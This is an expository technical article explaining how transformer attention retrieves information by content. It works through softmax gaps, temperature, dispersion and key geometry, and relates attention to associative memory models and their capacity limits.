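# Content-addressable lookup in transformers: how attention keys select memory and why their geometry matters

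## What does it mean that attention looks things up by content?

Attention carries information from one position of a text to another inside a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. To continue a text, a model constantly has to use things from earlier in it, such as a name, a number, or the definition of a variable. At each position, attention computes a vector that encodes what to fetch, compares it with a vector attached to each available position, and retrieves mostly the content of the position whose vector matches best. A memory that is searched this way is called content-addressable. The geometry of the vectors determines which position's content is retrieved and how much content from other positions is mixed in.

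Ordinary computer memory works by location instead. A program supplies the number of a slot and the hardware returns its contents, so the program must already have the address of its data. *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (Manea, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes chips that look data up by content. The user supplies a pattern, circuits in every row of the memory compare it with their stored keys at the same time, and the chip reports which row matches, or how closely each one does. Network equipment has long used such chips to route packets. They are expensive because every cell needs its own comparison circuit, but an incomplete or partly wrong query can still find its item if the chip accepts the closest match.

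### One lookup, with numbers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers read from and write to, and that does no processing of its own. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and independently.

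A head multiplies the residual vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query encodes what to look for. The head compares it with the keys at other positions and returns the value from a position whose key matches. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used residual vectors of 512 numbers, eight heads per layer, and a head dimension d (the length of each query and key) of 64.

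For a query at position i and a key at position j, the score is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the square root of d:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the values blended in those proportions:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

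With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In a model that predicts the next token, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The network sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero.

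The division by √d controls the scale of the attention scores. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance d. With d = 64, the dot product would typically have a magnitude of around 8, which the division reduces to around 1. Vaswani and colleagues conjectured that without this division the softmax would saturate, leaving gradients too small to learn from.

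Suppose a text contains the facts that Ann's car is red, Ben's is green and Cleo's is blue. As a simplification, let each fact occupy a single position, and let the values for red, green and blue be (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10). The current position needs the colour of Ben's car. Its query scores 4 against Ben's key and 0 against the other two. The exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 1, which sum to 56.6, so the weights are about 0.965 for Ben and 0.018 each for Ann and Cleo. The output is roughly (0.35, 9.82).

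That is close to green, but the red and blue cars contributed (0.35, 0.18) of the total. The part of a retrieved value that comes from items other than the one sought is called crosstalk. The head always returns a weighted average rather than picking one item, so the result resembles a lookup only when one weight is close to 1. If all three scores had been equal, the output would have been (6.67, 6.67), which doesn't match the colour of any of the cars.

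### The key finds, the value answers

The key determines whether the head finds an item, and the value determines what it returns. The head computes the two with different matrices, so they need not resemble each other. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare keys to the index at the back of a book, which shows where a subject is discussed but leaves out what the text on the page says about it. They also point out that the separation is useful because keys should be easy to tell apart while values should preserve content faithfully, and a single vector would have to compromise between the two. For example, if Ann and Cleo both drove red cars, their values should be identical and their keys should be as different as possible.

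Elhage and colleagues made this division precise. Writing x for the residual vectors, a head's score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

What the head adds to the residual stream depends only on another product, $W_O W_V$, where $W_O$ is the matrix that maps the blended value back to full size. The first product belongs to the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends, and the second belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment to show that the two circuits can be studied separately. The model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only models they studied, setting aside normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens,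 because the only nonlinearity was in computing the attention weights.

Separating the QK and OV circuits can cause errors, because the attended position alone determines what a head returns from it, and the query controls only how much of it arrives. For example, a one-layer model may learn, in a single head, that an earlier "keep" followed later by "in" makes "mind" likely, and that an earlier "keep" followed later by "at" makes "bay" likely. The QK circuit links "in" and "at" to "keep". Once the head attends to "keep", the OV circuit raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whichever word sent the query. The same head must therefore also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the trained heads of their small models.

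The OV circuits in these models mostly copied tokens. By a summary measure based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one single-layer model significantly raised the probability of the tokens they attended to. Elhage and colleagues call this measure strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can score well on it and still lower the probability of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

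Lookup by content can include lookup by position. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) attached an external memory to a neural network. They noted that addressing by content is strictly more general than addressing by location, because a memory cell's content can include its location. They still gave their network a separate mechanism for stepping from one cell to the next, and found it essential for some kinds of generalisation. The original transformer used the more general method, adding a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector so that keys could also encode position. Elhage and colleagues found heads in their one-layer models that used position almost exclusively, including one that attended to the present token or the one just before it. Such a head still matches queries against keys, but its keys encode where a token is rather than what it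 is.

### Memory in the text and memory in the weights

A language model also has a different kind of memory, which stores information in its weights that its context doesn't contain. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. A transformer with no attention layers can learn this pair from the current token alone, because the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions can store which word tends to follow which. But if a document states that the code for the back door is 4471, and the code was made up this morning, after training, it can't be in the weights. The model computes the keys and values that hold the code when it processes the sentence, and it can use the code only while the sentence or those keys and values remain available.

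Attention searches this second kind of memory, which is held in the context and is the subject here. The weights contribute to this search the rule for making queries, keys and values from whatever text arrives.

A model's trained weights, like its context, can be described as a memory with keys and values. Gershman and colleagues review a proof by Irie and others that a linear layer trained by gradient descent computes exactly what a certain key-value memory would, with every training input as a key and the error the layer made on it as the value. But training adds all these entries together into one matrix, while attention keeps a separate key for each position, which a researcher can read out, measure and alter.

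### From Kohonen's matrix to the transformer

Memories that add their entries together are half a century old. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of a key vector k and a data vector v by summing their products into a single matrix, and recalled an item by multiplying that matrix by its key. Recalling item r gives

$$\hat{v}_r = c\,\lVert k_r\rVert^2\, v_r \;+\; c\sum_{p \neq r} (k_p \cdot k_r)\, v_p$$

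where c is a constant. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, the second term vanishes, and if they also have equal lengths, one choice of c makes every recall perfect. Otherwise the second term remains, and Kohonen's name for it was crosstalk. For keys of equal length, each unwanted item intrudes in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its key and the key sought. The quality of this memory is thus entirely a matter of how its keys lie relative to one another.

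Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, objected that linear memories of this type cannot choose between stored answers. Given a cue that is 0.6 of one stimulus and 0.4 of another, they return 0.6 of one answer plus 0.4 of the other, which is usually meaningless. Hopfield instead proposed a network of on-off units that switch one at a time, each according to whether its total input exceeds a threshold, until the network settles into a stable pattern. These stable patterns are the memories, and they need no separate keys because part of a pattern serves as the cue for the rest. For example, he wrote that an ideal memory should restore the full bibliographic reference to a paper by Kramers and Wannier from "& Wannier, (1941)", or even from a misspelling of the name. In his simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns,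 a start with up to five units wrong led to the nearest memory more than 90% of the time.

The softmax is a milder version of Hopfield's nonlinearity. Gershman and colleagues describe all of these memories with one scheme, which measures the similarity between the query and each key, applies a function that increases the differences between the similarities, and sums the values using the results as weights. Without that function, the scheme is Kohonen's memory, now known as linear attention, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size sum of their products. With the softmax, it is the transformer's attention. Always taking the single best match would be ideal without noise, but with noise, a small disturbance could cause the wrong item to be returned.

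Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, closed the circle from the other side. They generalised Hopfield's network to continuous vectors and derived a new update rule,

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi)$$

in which the columns of X are the stored patterns, ξ is the current state, and β controls how sharply the softmax discriminates. Setting β to 1/√d and mapping the result through a further matrix gives transformer attention. When the stored patterns are well separated, one update typically suffices, which matters because a transformer applies each layer only once. The correspondence is exact for the attention weights. On the output side it needs one adjustment, since in the derivation the values are a function of the keys, and a transformer gives them a matrix of their own. That independence is a departure from Hopfield, whose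 memories were their own addresses. An intermediate step came from the memory in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016), whose cells each consisted of a learned address vector and a separate content vector.

### Angles and lengths

Whether the softmax really answers Hopfield's complaint depends on how large the scores are. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 produce weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which is even less decisive than the linear memory. Multiply both scores by 20 and the weights become 0.98 and 0.02. Graves and colleagues had an explicit control for this. Their network compared vectors by cosine alone, which ignores length, and then multiplied the result by a separate number, the "key strength", before the softmax. (Their "key" was the vector sent out to search the memory, which in a transformer is the query.)

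A standard transformer head has no such control. Its 1/√d is a constant, so the sharpness has to come from the vectors themselves. Writing out the dot product makes this visible:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert \,\lVert k_j\rVert \cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here θ is the angle between the query and the key, and the double bars denote length. With d = 64 and both vectors of length 8, a cosine of 0.5 gives the score of 4 from the lookup of Ben's car. A cosine of 0.25 gives the same score if the key is twice as long. The query's length scales every score in a lookup equally, so it changes how sharp the weights are but not the order of the candidates. A key's length scales only its own score, so a long key can outscore a shorter one that is better aligned with the query. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the query and key are closely aligned, so angles and lengths need to be analyzed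 separately.

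## How far must the matching key stand out?

The lead that a matching key needs depends on how many other keys there are. In the lookup of Ben's car, the matching key scored 4 higher than its two competitors and received a weight of 0.965. Suppose the text then describes more people's cars, and all their keys score 0 against the query for Ben. Each new key adds 1 to the sum of the exponentials. With 55 competitors, the matching key's weight falls to about half, although its score hasn't changed.

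### The gap and the number of items

Adding a constant to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor and leaves the weights as they were, so only differences between scores matter. Write $s_*$ for the score of the matching key, and call the difference between it and the score of the strongest competitor the gap, g. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_*}$ gives the weight on the match:

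$$a_* = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq *} e^{-(s_*-s_j)}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

The inequality holds because each of the n−1 competitors trails by at least g. It becomes an equality when they all trail by exactly g, as in Ben's case. Solving for g shows that a weight of at least 1−ε is guaranteed when

$$g \;\geq\; \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The first term grows with the number of items, and the second depends on how much crosstalk is tolerable. The second term is zero for a weight of 0.5 and ln 99, or about 4.6, for a weight of 0.99.

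| Items | Gap for a weight of 0.5 | Gap for a weight of 0.99 | Weight if the gap stays at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 0.57 |
| 4,096 | 8.3 | 12.9 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 0.0007 |

(The last three columns assume the worst case, in which every competitor trails by exactly the gap.)

The required gap grows only logarithmically with the number of items, so going from 8 items to a million less than triples the gap needed to give the matching key an attention weight of 0.99. But if a head's gap stays at 6.5 as the memory grows from 8 items to 4,096, its nearly perfect lookup degrades until 86% of the output is crosstalk.

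The lengths of the query and keys limit the gap. With d = 64 and a query and keys of length 8, the highest possible score is 8. If all competing keys are at right angles to the query, the gap is at most 8, which is enough to give the matching key a weight of 0.99 among up to 31 items. To reach the same weight among 4,096 items, the product of the query's and matching key's lengths must be at least 103, so each length must be a little over 10 if they are equal.

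### Temperature

A model can widen all its gaps at once by dividing every score by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax. A gap of g then becomes g/T. At T = 1/2, a gap of 6.5 becomes 13, which brings the weight among 4,096 items back to 0.99. Doubling the length of the query would do the same. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, use "temperature" for the number that divides the raw dot product, and distinguish it from the sampling temperature, which adjusts the probabilities of a language model's possible next words. The original transformer fixes the attention temperature at √d. For scores already divided by √d, the standard temperature is 1.

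As T approaches zero, attention becomes hard attention, in which the key with the highest score gets all the weight, however small its lead. If several keys tie for the highest score, they share the weight equally. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, calls this average-hard attention. It also lists unique-hard attention, which gives all the weight to one position even when there is a tie, and so can't average over all positions as the other kinds can.

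Hard attention would make the number of competitors irrelevant, but it is difficult to train. A small change in a score usually doesn't change a hard choice, so there is no gradient to learn from. A very sharp softmax has a milder form of the same problem. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, note that large transformers trained with hard attention tend not to work well.

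Most models therefore keep a fixed temperature above zero, and Veličković and colleagues prove that their lookups must eventually fail as the input grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, every item's weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/T} \;\leq\; a_j \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/T}$$

With δ and T fixed, every weight, including the match's, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, an effect called dispersion. A trained transformer can't avoid it by producing larger scores for longer texts. It has a finite vocabulary, its layers are continuous functions, and each attention head outputs an average of its values, so its queries and keys stay within a region whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that only has to work up to some maximum length, since a large enough gap exists for any such length. Yang and colleagues let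 the parameters of their hand-built transformers depend on a maximum length.

δ determines how soon dispersion matters in practice. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's open language models and measured the spread of scores in every head. The spread ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69, and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B, with an average of 5.82. Since the gap can't exceed the spread, the formula above gives the maximum weight a single token can receive. Among 4,000 tokens, that maximum is about 7% for a spread of 5.69 and more than 99% for a spread of 14.78. A head with an average spread in these models therefore can't pick out one token from the whole file, though some heads could.

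Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why training leaves the spreads so small. Errors in the training labels discourage very large weights, and once the softmax is sharp enough for the training examples, little gradient remains to push the wrong scores further down.

They also trained a small network with a single attention head to report a feature of the largest item in sets of at most 16, then tested it on larger sets without further training. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 70.1% at 512, 22.6% at 4,096 and 12.4% at 16,384. As a partial remedy, they proposed an adaptive temperature. The head computes its weights, uses their entropy to measure how spread out they are, and lowers the temperature according to a curve fitted in advance. This raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 22.6% to 24.9% at 4,096. These small gains suggest that dispersion was not the head's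 only problem.

Adaptive temperature did better in a second experiment, where Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B to carry out thirty algorithms written as text. The model with adaptive temperature beat the standard one on nearly all of them. They had to fine-tune the model with it, because adding it only at test time worked poorly. Numbers in these texts often span several tokens, so forcing all the attention onto one token is a mistake.

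### Matching the temperature to the number of competitors

If the required gap grows with ln n, an obvious remedy is to lower the temperature as 1/ln n, and Veličković and colleagues cite earlier methods that multiply the scores by ln n. When all competitors trail by g before the multiplication, the weight on the match becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-g}}$$

As n grows, this approaches 1 if g is above 1 and 0 if g is below 1. So even with the schedule, the head must separate the match from its competitors by some minimum amount.

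Mohsenvand (2026) tested such a schedule on the card game SET in *Attention Is Only as Good as Its Witnesses*, and took the idea to its zero-temperature limit in a November 2026 revision, *Attention at Absolute Zero*. Each card in SET has several attributes, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. Given one card in hand, a layer had to determine whether any two cards on the table would complete a set with it, so it compared pairs of cards rather than single cards. A table of 48 cards has 1,128 pairs.

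Mohsenvand set the scores by hand, so nothing depended on training. A pair's score drops by 1.5/T for each attribute on which it fails, so a near miss, which fails on one, scores 1.5/T below a true set. For a table with P pairs, he chose the temperature T that makes this gap equal to ln(2P). Even if every pair were a near miss, the exponentials of their scores would then add up to only half that of one true set. A threshold between these two totals therefore separates tables that contain a set from those that don't.

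With six attributes per card, this schedule gave the right answer on every test deal up to 364 cards. A fixed temperature suited to 8 cards began to produce errors at 48 cards, and one suited to 32 cards began to produce them at 256. With four attributes per card, the fixed 8-card temperature gave the right answer on only 66.7% of 32-card deals, where guessing would be right half the time.

The fixed temperatures lasted longer than the worst case suggests because most pairs fail on several attributes and add almost nothing to the sum. If 100 of 4,095 competitors trail by g and the rest by g + 10, together they add as much as 100.2 competitors trailing by g. When Mohsenvand counted only the pairs that fail on a single attribute, his formula predicted to within 0.3 the gap at which the SET layers began to fail. He also proved that, in the worst case, deciding whether a match exists requires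 a gap of at least the logarithm of the number of candidates, and he checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It was already known that ordinary attention over single keys needs scores that grow with the logarithm of the length.

Sharpening also helped layers that had learned SET from examples. They were right on 72.0% of 364-card tables at a positive temperature and 99.8% at zero temperature. Their scores usually ranked the right pair first, but at a positive temperature the many wrong pairs together outweighed it.

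### When the wrong key scores highest

Mohsenvand expected the same fix to work for finding the largest item. In his version of the task, each item has one of ten classes and a random priority between 0 and 1, and the network must report the class of the item with the highest priority. Before running the experiment, he predicted that a softmax network trained on small sets would answer at least 95% of 4,096-item sets correctly if he switched its attention to zero temperature, but it answered 36.3% correctly.

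Dispersion can't cause errors at zero temperature, because the highest score gets all the weight. The remaining errors are misrankings, in which a wrong item scores higher than the right one. Mohsenvand traced them to the learned scores, which depended slightly on an item's class as well as its priority. Class affected the score only as much as a priority difference of 0.0019 to 0.0060 would. Among 16 random priorities, the top two differ by about 0.059 on average, so the class effect almost never changed an answer in training. Among 4,096, they differ by about 0.00024, so an item from a favoured class can easily outscore the item with the highest priority.

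A simulation that added these class offsets to otherwise perfect scores predicted the zero-temperature accuracy at 4,096 items to within 0.5 percentage points on average across 20 networks. That is strong evidence that the offsets caused the failure.

Dispersion means that the gap g is positive but too small for n, while misranking means that g is negative. Lowering the temperature multiplies the gap without changing its sign. If the right key scores 0.1 below a single competitor, it still receives a weight of 0.475 at T = 1, and the output is a blend of the two values. At T = 0.01 its weight is about 0.00005, so the output is almost entirely the competitor's value. Setting a head's temperature to zero is therefore a useful diagnostic, because it removes errors due to dispersion and leaves those due to misranking.

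Misranking probably also explains why adaptive temperature helped so little on this task. Even with perfect scores, finding a maximum is harder than looking up a name, because the gap between the top two items shrinks roughly as 1/n. If scores are proportional to priority, adjusting the temperature only with the logarithm of n will not compensate for that shrinking gap.

Correcting a misranking requires better scores. Mohsenvand built another network that was told exactly which item in every pair had the higher priority. It counted how many rivals beat each item and chose the item with the lowest count. Averaged over ten training runs, its accuracy was at least 99.97% at every size up to 16,384 items. A control network with the same inputs, but with soft counting and a softmax at a positive temperature, reached only 41.97% at 4,096 items. With the temperature set to zero, the same trained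 weights were right at least 99.98% of the time. However, both networks were given the exact comparisons, which are most of what the task requires.

These results warrant caution. Mohsenvand's softmax networks fell up to 18.5 points short of the accuracy that Veličković and colleagues had published, so his 36.3% can't be compared directly with their 22.6%. A second attempt with a weaker penalty on large weights came closer, and got 32.5% right at zero temperature. He also reports that AI systems produced the code and proofs under his direction. The class-offset explanation held in both sets of networks, but it would be good for someone else to reproduce it.

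A higher temperature can be the better choice when the evidence is noisy and no single item holds the answer. Demir and Doğan studied a simplified transformer that estimates a linear relationship from examples in its context. In their analysis, which replaces the softmax with an approximation, the expected error depends on the temperature τ as

$$\frac{A}{\tau^2} - \frac{B}{\tau} + C$$

and is lowest at τ = 2A/B. Noise in the examples increases A but leaves B unchanged, so noisier examples call for a higher temperature and a more even blend. Demir and Doğan also found that adjusting the attention temperature improved the answers of two pretrained language models, GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, when the examples in their prompts were noisy.

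## How many addresses fit in a key space?

Lowering the temperature only enlarges existing differences between scores. When all keys have the same length, those differences come entirely from angles. If the query points in the same direction as its matching key, each competing key's score depends on the cosine between that key and the matching one. A key used this way is an item's address, and the number of items a head can tell apart depends on how many addresses fit in d dimensions without any two being too close together.

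If every pair of keys must have a cosine of exactly zero, a d-dimensional space can hold only d keys, because it has only d directions at right angles to one another. The simplest such set uses one-hot keys, each with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in all others. Yang and colleagues include a lookup built on these keys among their recipes. The query has a dot product of 1 with the right key and 0 with the rest, but the keys need as many coordinates as the longest text has positions. A head with d = 128 could address 128 items, and the key of a 129th would have a nonzero cosine with at least one of the others.

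### Nearly orthogonal keys

Far more keys fit if small overlaps are acceptable, and random keys are enough to show it. Let a coin flip decide whether each coordinate of each key is +1/√d or −1/√d, so that every key has length 1. The dot product of two different keys, which is also their cosine, is then a sum of d terms that are each +1/d or −1/d with equal chance. The terms mostly cancel and leave a typical overlap of 1/√d. Much larger overlaps are exponentially rare:

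$$P\big(|k_i\cdot k_j| > \varepsilon\big) \;\leq\; 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

A set of n keys has fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than ε is at most $n^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. This is below 1 when

$$d \;>\; \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and if random keys have any chance of success, a suitable set must exist. Yang and colleagues use a larger constant, setting d to 12k·ln(2n)/ε² rounded up, which keeps the chance of failure down to 1/nᵏ.

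Solving for n instead gives about $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ keys, so the number of keys grows exponentially with d. For ε = 0.5, every 11 extra coordinates double the number of keys. Halving ε quadruples the coordinates required for the same number of keys. The construction is equivalent to applying the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to the n one-hot keys. The lemma states that a random projection into relatively few dimensions nearly preserves the distances within a set of points.

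With d = 128 and n = 4,096, the typical overlap is 1/√128, or about 0.09. Each query has 4,095 competing keys, and the largest of that many random overlaps is around √(2 ln 4,095) ≈ 4.1 times the typical size, or 0.36. This estimate is a little high, as fewer than one query in ten would have an overlap that large.

How large must the scores be for the right key to get a weight of 0.99? Write s for its score, which is the product of the query's and key's lengths divided by √d. If all 4,095 competitors overlapped by 0.36, the gap would be 0.64s. The required gap for this many items is 12.9, so s would have to be about 20. But most competitors overlap far less than that, and about half have negative cosines. Averaged over random keys, $e^{s\cos\theta}$ is about $e^{s^2/2d}$, so the weight on the match is roughly

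$$a_* \approx \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-s+s^2/2d}}$$

The matching key's weight reaches 0.99 at s = 13.6. Exactly orthogonal keys would need a score of 12.9, so packing 4,096 keys into 128 dimensions raises the required score by only 0.7. Even a competing key with an overlap of 0.36 gets a weight below 0.0002. To reach a score of 13.6, the query and keys would need lengths of about 12.4 each. With lengths of 11.3, which is typical when each coordinate has a variance of 1, the weight would be 0.92.

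### The same overlaps without the softmax

Linear attention copes much worse with these keys. As in Kohonen's memory, every unwanted value intrudes in proportion to the overlap between its key and the one sought. Each overlap has a mean square of 1/d. If the values point in random directions and have similar lengths, the squared lengths of the unwanted terms add up, and the ratio of noise to signal is

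$$\frac{\lVert\text{noise}\rVert^2}{\lVert\text{signal}\rVert^2} \approx \frac{n}{d}$$

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio for keys and values with Gaussian coordinates. For 4,096 items and d = 128, the ratio is 32, which makes the crosstalk more than five times as long as the value sought. Keeping the ratio to a tenth would limit the memory to about 13 items. Accurate recall of the value itself therefore stops when n is somewhere around d or below, even though exponentially many nearly orthogonal keys exist. Each overlap between keys is harmless alone, but a linear memory adds every stored value to the output in proportion to its key's overlap with the query.

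The softmax exponentiates the overlaps before adding them. Zhong and colleagues compare the two with a formula that covers any similarity function κ:

$$\frac{\lVert\text{noise}\rVert^2}{\lVert\text{signal}\rVert^2} \approx n\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(k_j,k_i)^2\big]}{\kappa(k_i,k_i)^2}$$

With a plain dot product for κ, this ratio is again n/d. With the exponential and the usual division by √d, it becomes $n\,e^{-2(\sqrt d-1)}$. In the example, the ratio falls from 32 to about 0.0000045, so the length of the crosstalk is about 0.2% of the length of the value sought.

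At the same key lengths, the correct item gets a weight of 0.92, which leaves 8% for the wrong items. The crosstalk is smaller than 8% because the wrong items add thousands of small contributions in random directions, which mostly cancel. If the values shared a large component, it wouldn't cancel, and the crosstalk would be closer to 8%.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that d must grow as (ln n)² with the standard scaling, whereas the packing argument required it to grow only as ln n. The extra factor comes from the score scale. When the coordinates have variance 1, the matching score is about √d, and it must exceed ln n for the match to outweigh its competitors. Longer queries or keys would remove the need for the extra dimensions.

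The exponential can also be understood as a linear memory with much longer keys. It is a sum of powers, $1 + x + x^2/2 + x^3/6 + \cdots$, and the p-th power of a dot product is itself a dot product between vectors that list all products of p coordinates. The third-order term cubes the dot product, which leaves a match of 1 unchanged but shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001.

### Hopfield networks and sparse distributed memory

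Ramsauer and colleagues proved guarantees for softmax retrieval in their continuous Hopfield network. They define the separation of a stored pattern as

$$\Delta_i = x_i\cdot x_i - \max_{j\neq i}\, x_i\cdot x_j$$

When the query equals the pattern, βΔᵢ is simply the gap. They count a pattern as stored if a sphere around it, which doesn't overlap with the spheres of other patterns, contains a single fixed point to which every starting point in the sphere converges. (A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged.) Let M be the length of the longest pattern. If the query and the fixed point both lie within 1/(2βM) of the pattern, then the distance from the fixed point to the pattern is at most

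$$2e\,(n-1)\,M\,e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$$

This is the same requirement in another form, because the number of competitors times exp(−gap) also limited the softmax weight. Ramsauer and colleagues show that the distance between the query and the fixed point after one update shrinks exponentially as the separation grows, so well-separated patterns need only one update.

Their capacity theorem concerns random patterns of equal length, K√(d−1). With a chance of failure p, the network can store at least

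$$\sqrt{p}\;c^{(d-1)/4}$$

patterns, where c depends on β, K, d and p. The older Hopfield network stores about 0.138d random patterns if small errors are acceptable, or 18 at d = 128. Ramsauer and colleagues also cite a binary network with an exponential capacity of $2^{d/2}$, but its patterns attract only queries that are already almost exact. A network can thus have an enormous number of stable memories and still be unable to correct a faulty cue.

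The number of patterns the theorem guarantees depends heavily on its constants. Ramsauer and colleagues give two settings, both with β = 1 and p = 0.001. With d = 20 and K = 3, c is about 3.15 and the formula guarantees only about 7 patterns. With d = 75 and K = 1, c is about 1.37 and it guarantees about 11. The guarantee is much larger at higher d, exceeding 10¹⁴ with d = 128 and K = 3, but the matching score is then 1,143, nearly a hundred times what the 4,096 random keys needed. If β is 1/√128 instead, as in a transformer, and K = 1, c is below the theorem's minimum and the theorem guarantees nothing. Such a head wouldn't necessarily fail, because the theorem gives only a lower bound. "Exponential capacity" describes how that bound grows when scores can grow in proportion to d.

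Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, a 1988 model of how neurons might store patterns, has a quite different design but uses almost the same weighting. Each item has an address made of bits, and the neurons have fixed addresses scattered through the same space. To write an item, the memory adds the item's content to every neuron whose address differs from the item's in at most r bits. To read, it averages the contents of all neurons within r bits of the query. An item's influence on the result is therefore proportional to the number of neurons within range of both its address and the query.

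Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, show that this number falls almost exponentially as the query moves away from the item. Softmax attention gives nearly the same weights if queries and keys have length 1 and β is chosen to fit the radius r. A smaller radius corresponds to a larger β.

Random addresses in this memory are nearly orthogonal too. Two random 64-bit addresses differ in about 32 bits, which corresponds to a cosine of 0. Bricken and Pehlevan calculate that, for up to 1,024 random items, a radius of 11 bits gives the best signal-to-noise ratio. Two circles of that radius don't meet if their centres are more than 22 bits apart, so only about nine of 1,024 random items would influence a given query. The softmax would still give the others tiny weights. A radius of 5 bits stores the most items if queries are exact, and a radius of 15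 tolerates the most noise in the query. Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that attention compromises between these aims. They found that pretrained GPT-2 models met the conditions for the approximation, but the optimal radii assume random patterns, and a language model's keys may not resemble those.

### Capacity depends on what counts as recall

The limit of about d items for linear attention assumes that the output must closely resemble the stored value. A memory can hold many more if the output only has to be recognisable among a list of possible answers. Crosstalk spreads over all d directions, and only a small part of it points towards any particular wrong answer.

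Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, determined the limit for this kind of recall. They consider n random Gaussian keys, each paired with a random answer, and allow any d × d matrix as the memory. Recall succeeds if, for every key, the right answer scores higher than all the others. For large n and d, the boundary is at

$$d^2 = 2n\ln n$$

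A rough calculation explains the formula. The right answer scores about 1, while wrong ones scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of √n/d. The largest wrong score is about √(2 ln n) times that standard deviation, and setting this score equal to 1 gives the boundary. Barnfield and colleagues conjectured the constant 2 in an earlier version of the paper and proved it in August 2026. They showed that no matrix works below the boundary, and above it they constructed one that stores most pairs with Kohonen's sum and uses a small reserve of coordinates to correct those that fail. For Kohonen's sum alone, their proof needs a constant of 8.

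They also studied a weaker criterion, in which the right answer only has to score higher than the average of its strongest competitors, such as the top 1% or 10%. This guarantees it a place in that part of the ranking, which may be enough if later layers refine the choice. Under this criterion, the number of pairs can grow in proportion to d², without the logarithm.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) also estimate how much a fixed-size memory can hold, in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. Mamba is a language model design that replaces the growing list of keys and values with a state of fixed size. They reduced it to linear attention preceded by a short convolution, which places each key beside its value. They found that to recall facts with high probability, the state must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. To guarantee recall in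 every possible context, their bound requires the square of that amount, because the overlaps that partly cancel in a typical context all add up in the same direction in the worst one. When they projected the state of a trained model back onto the vocabulary, they recovered the table of stored facts, which suggests that the model had learned a compression of this kind.

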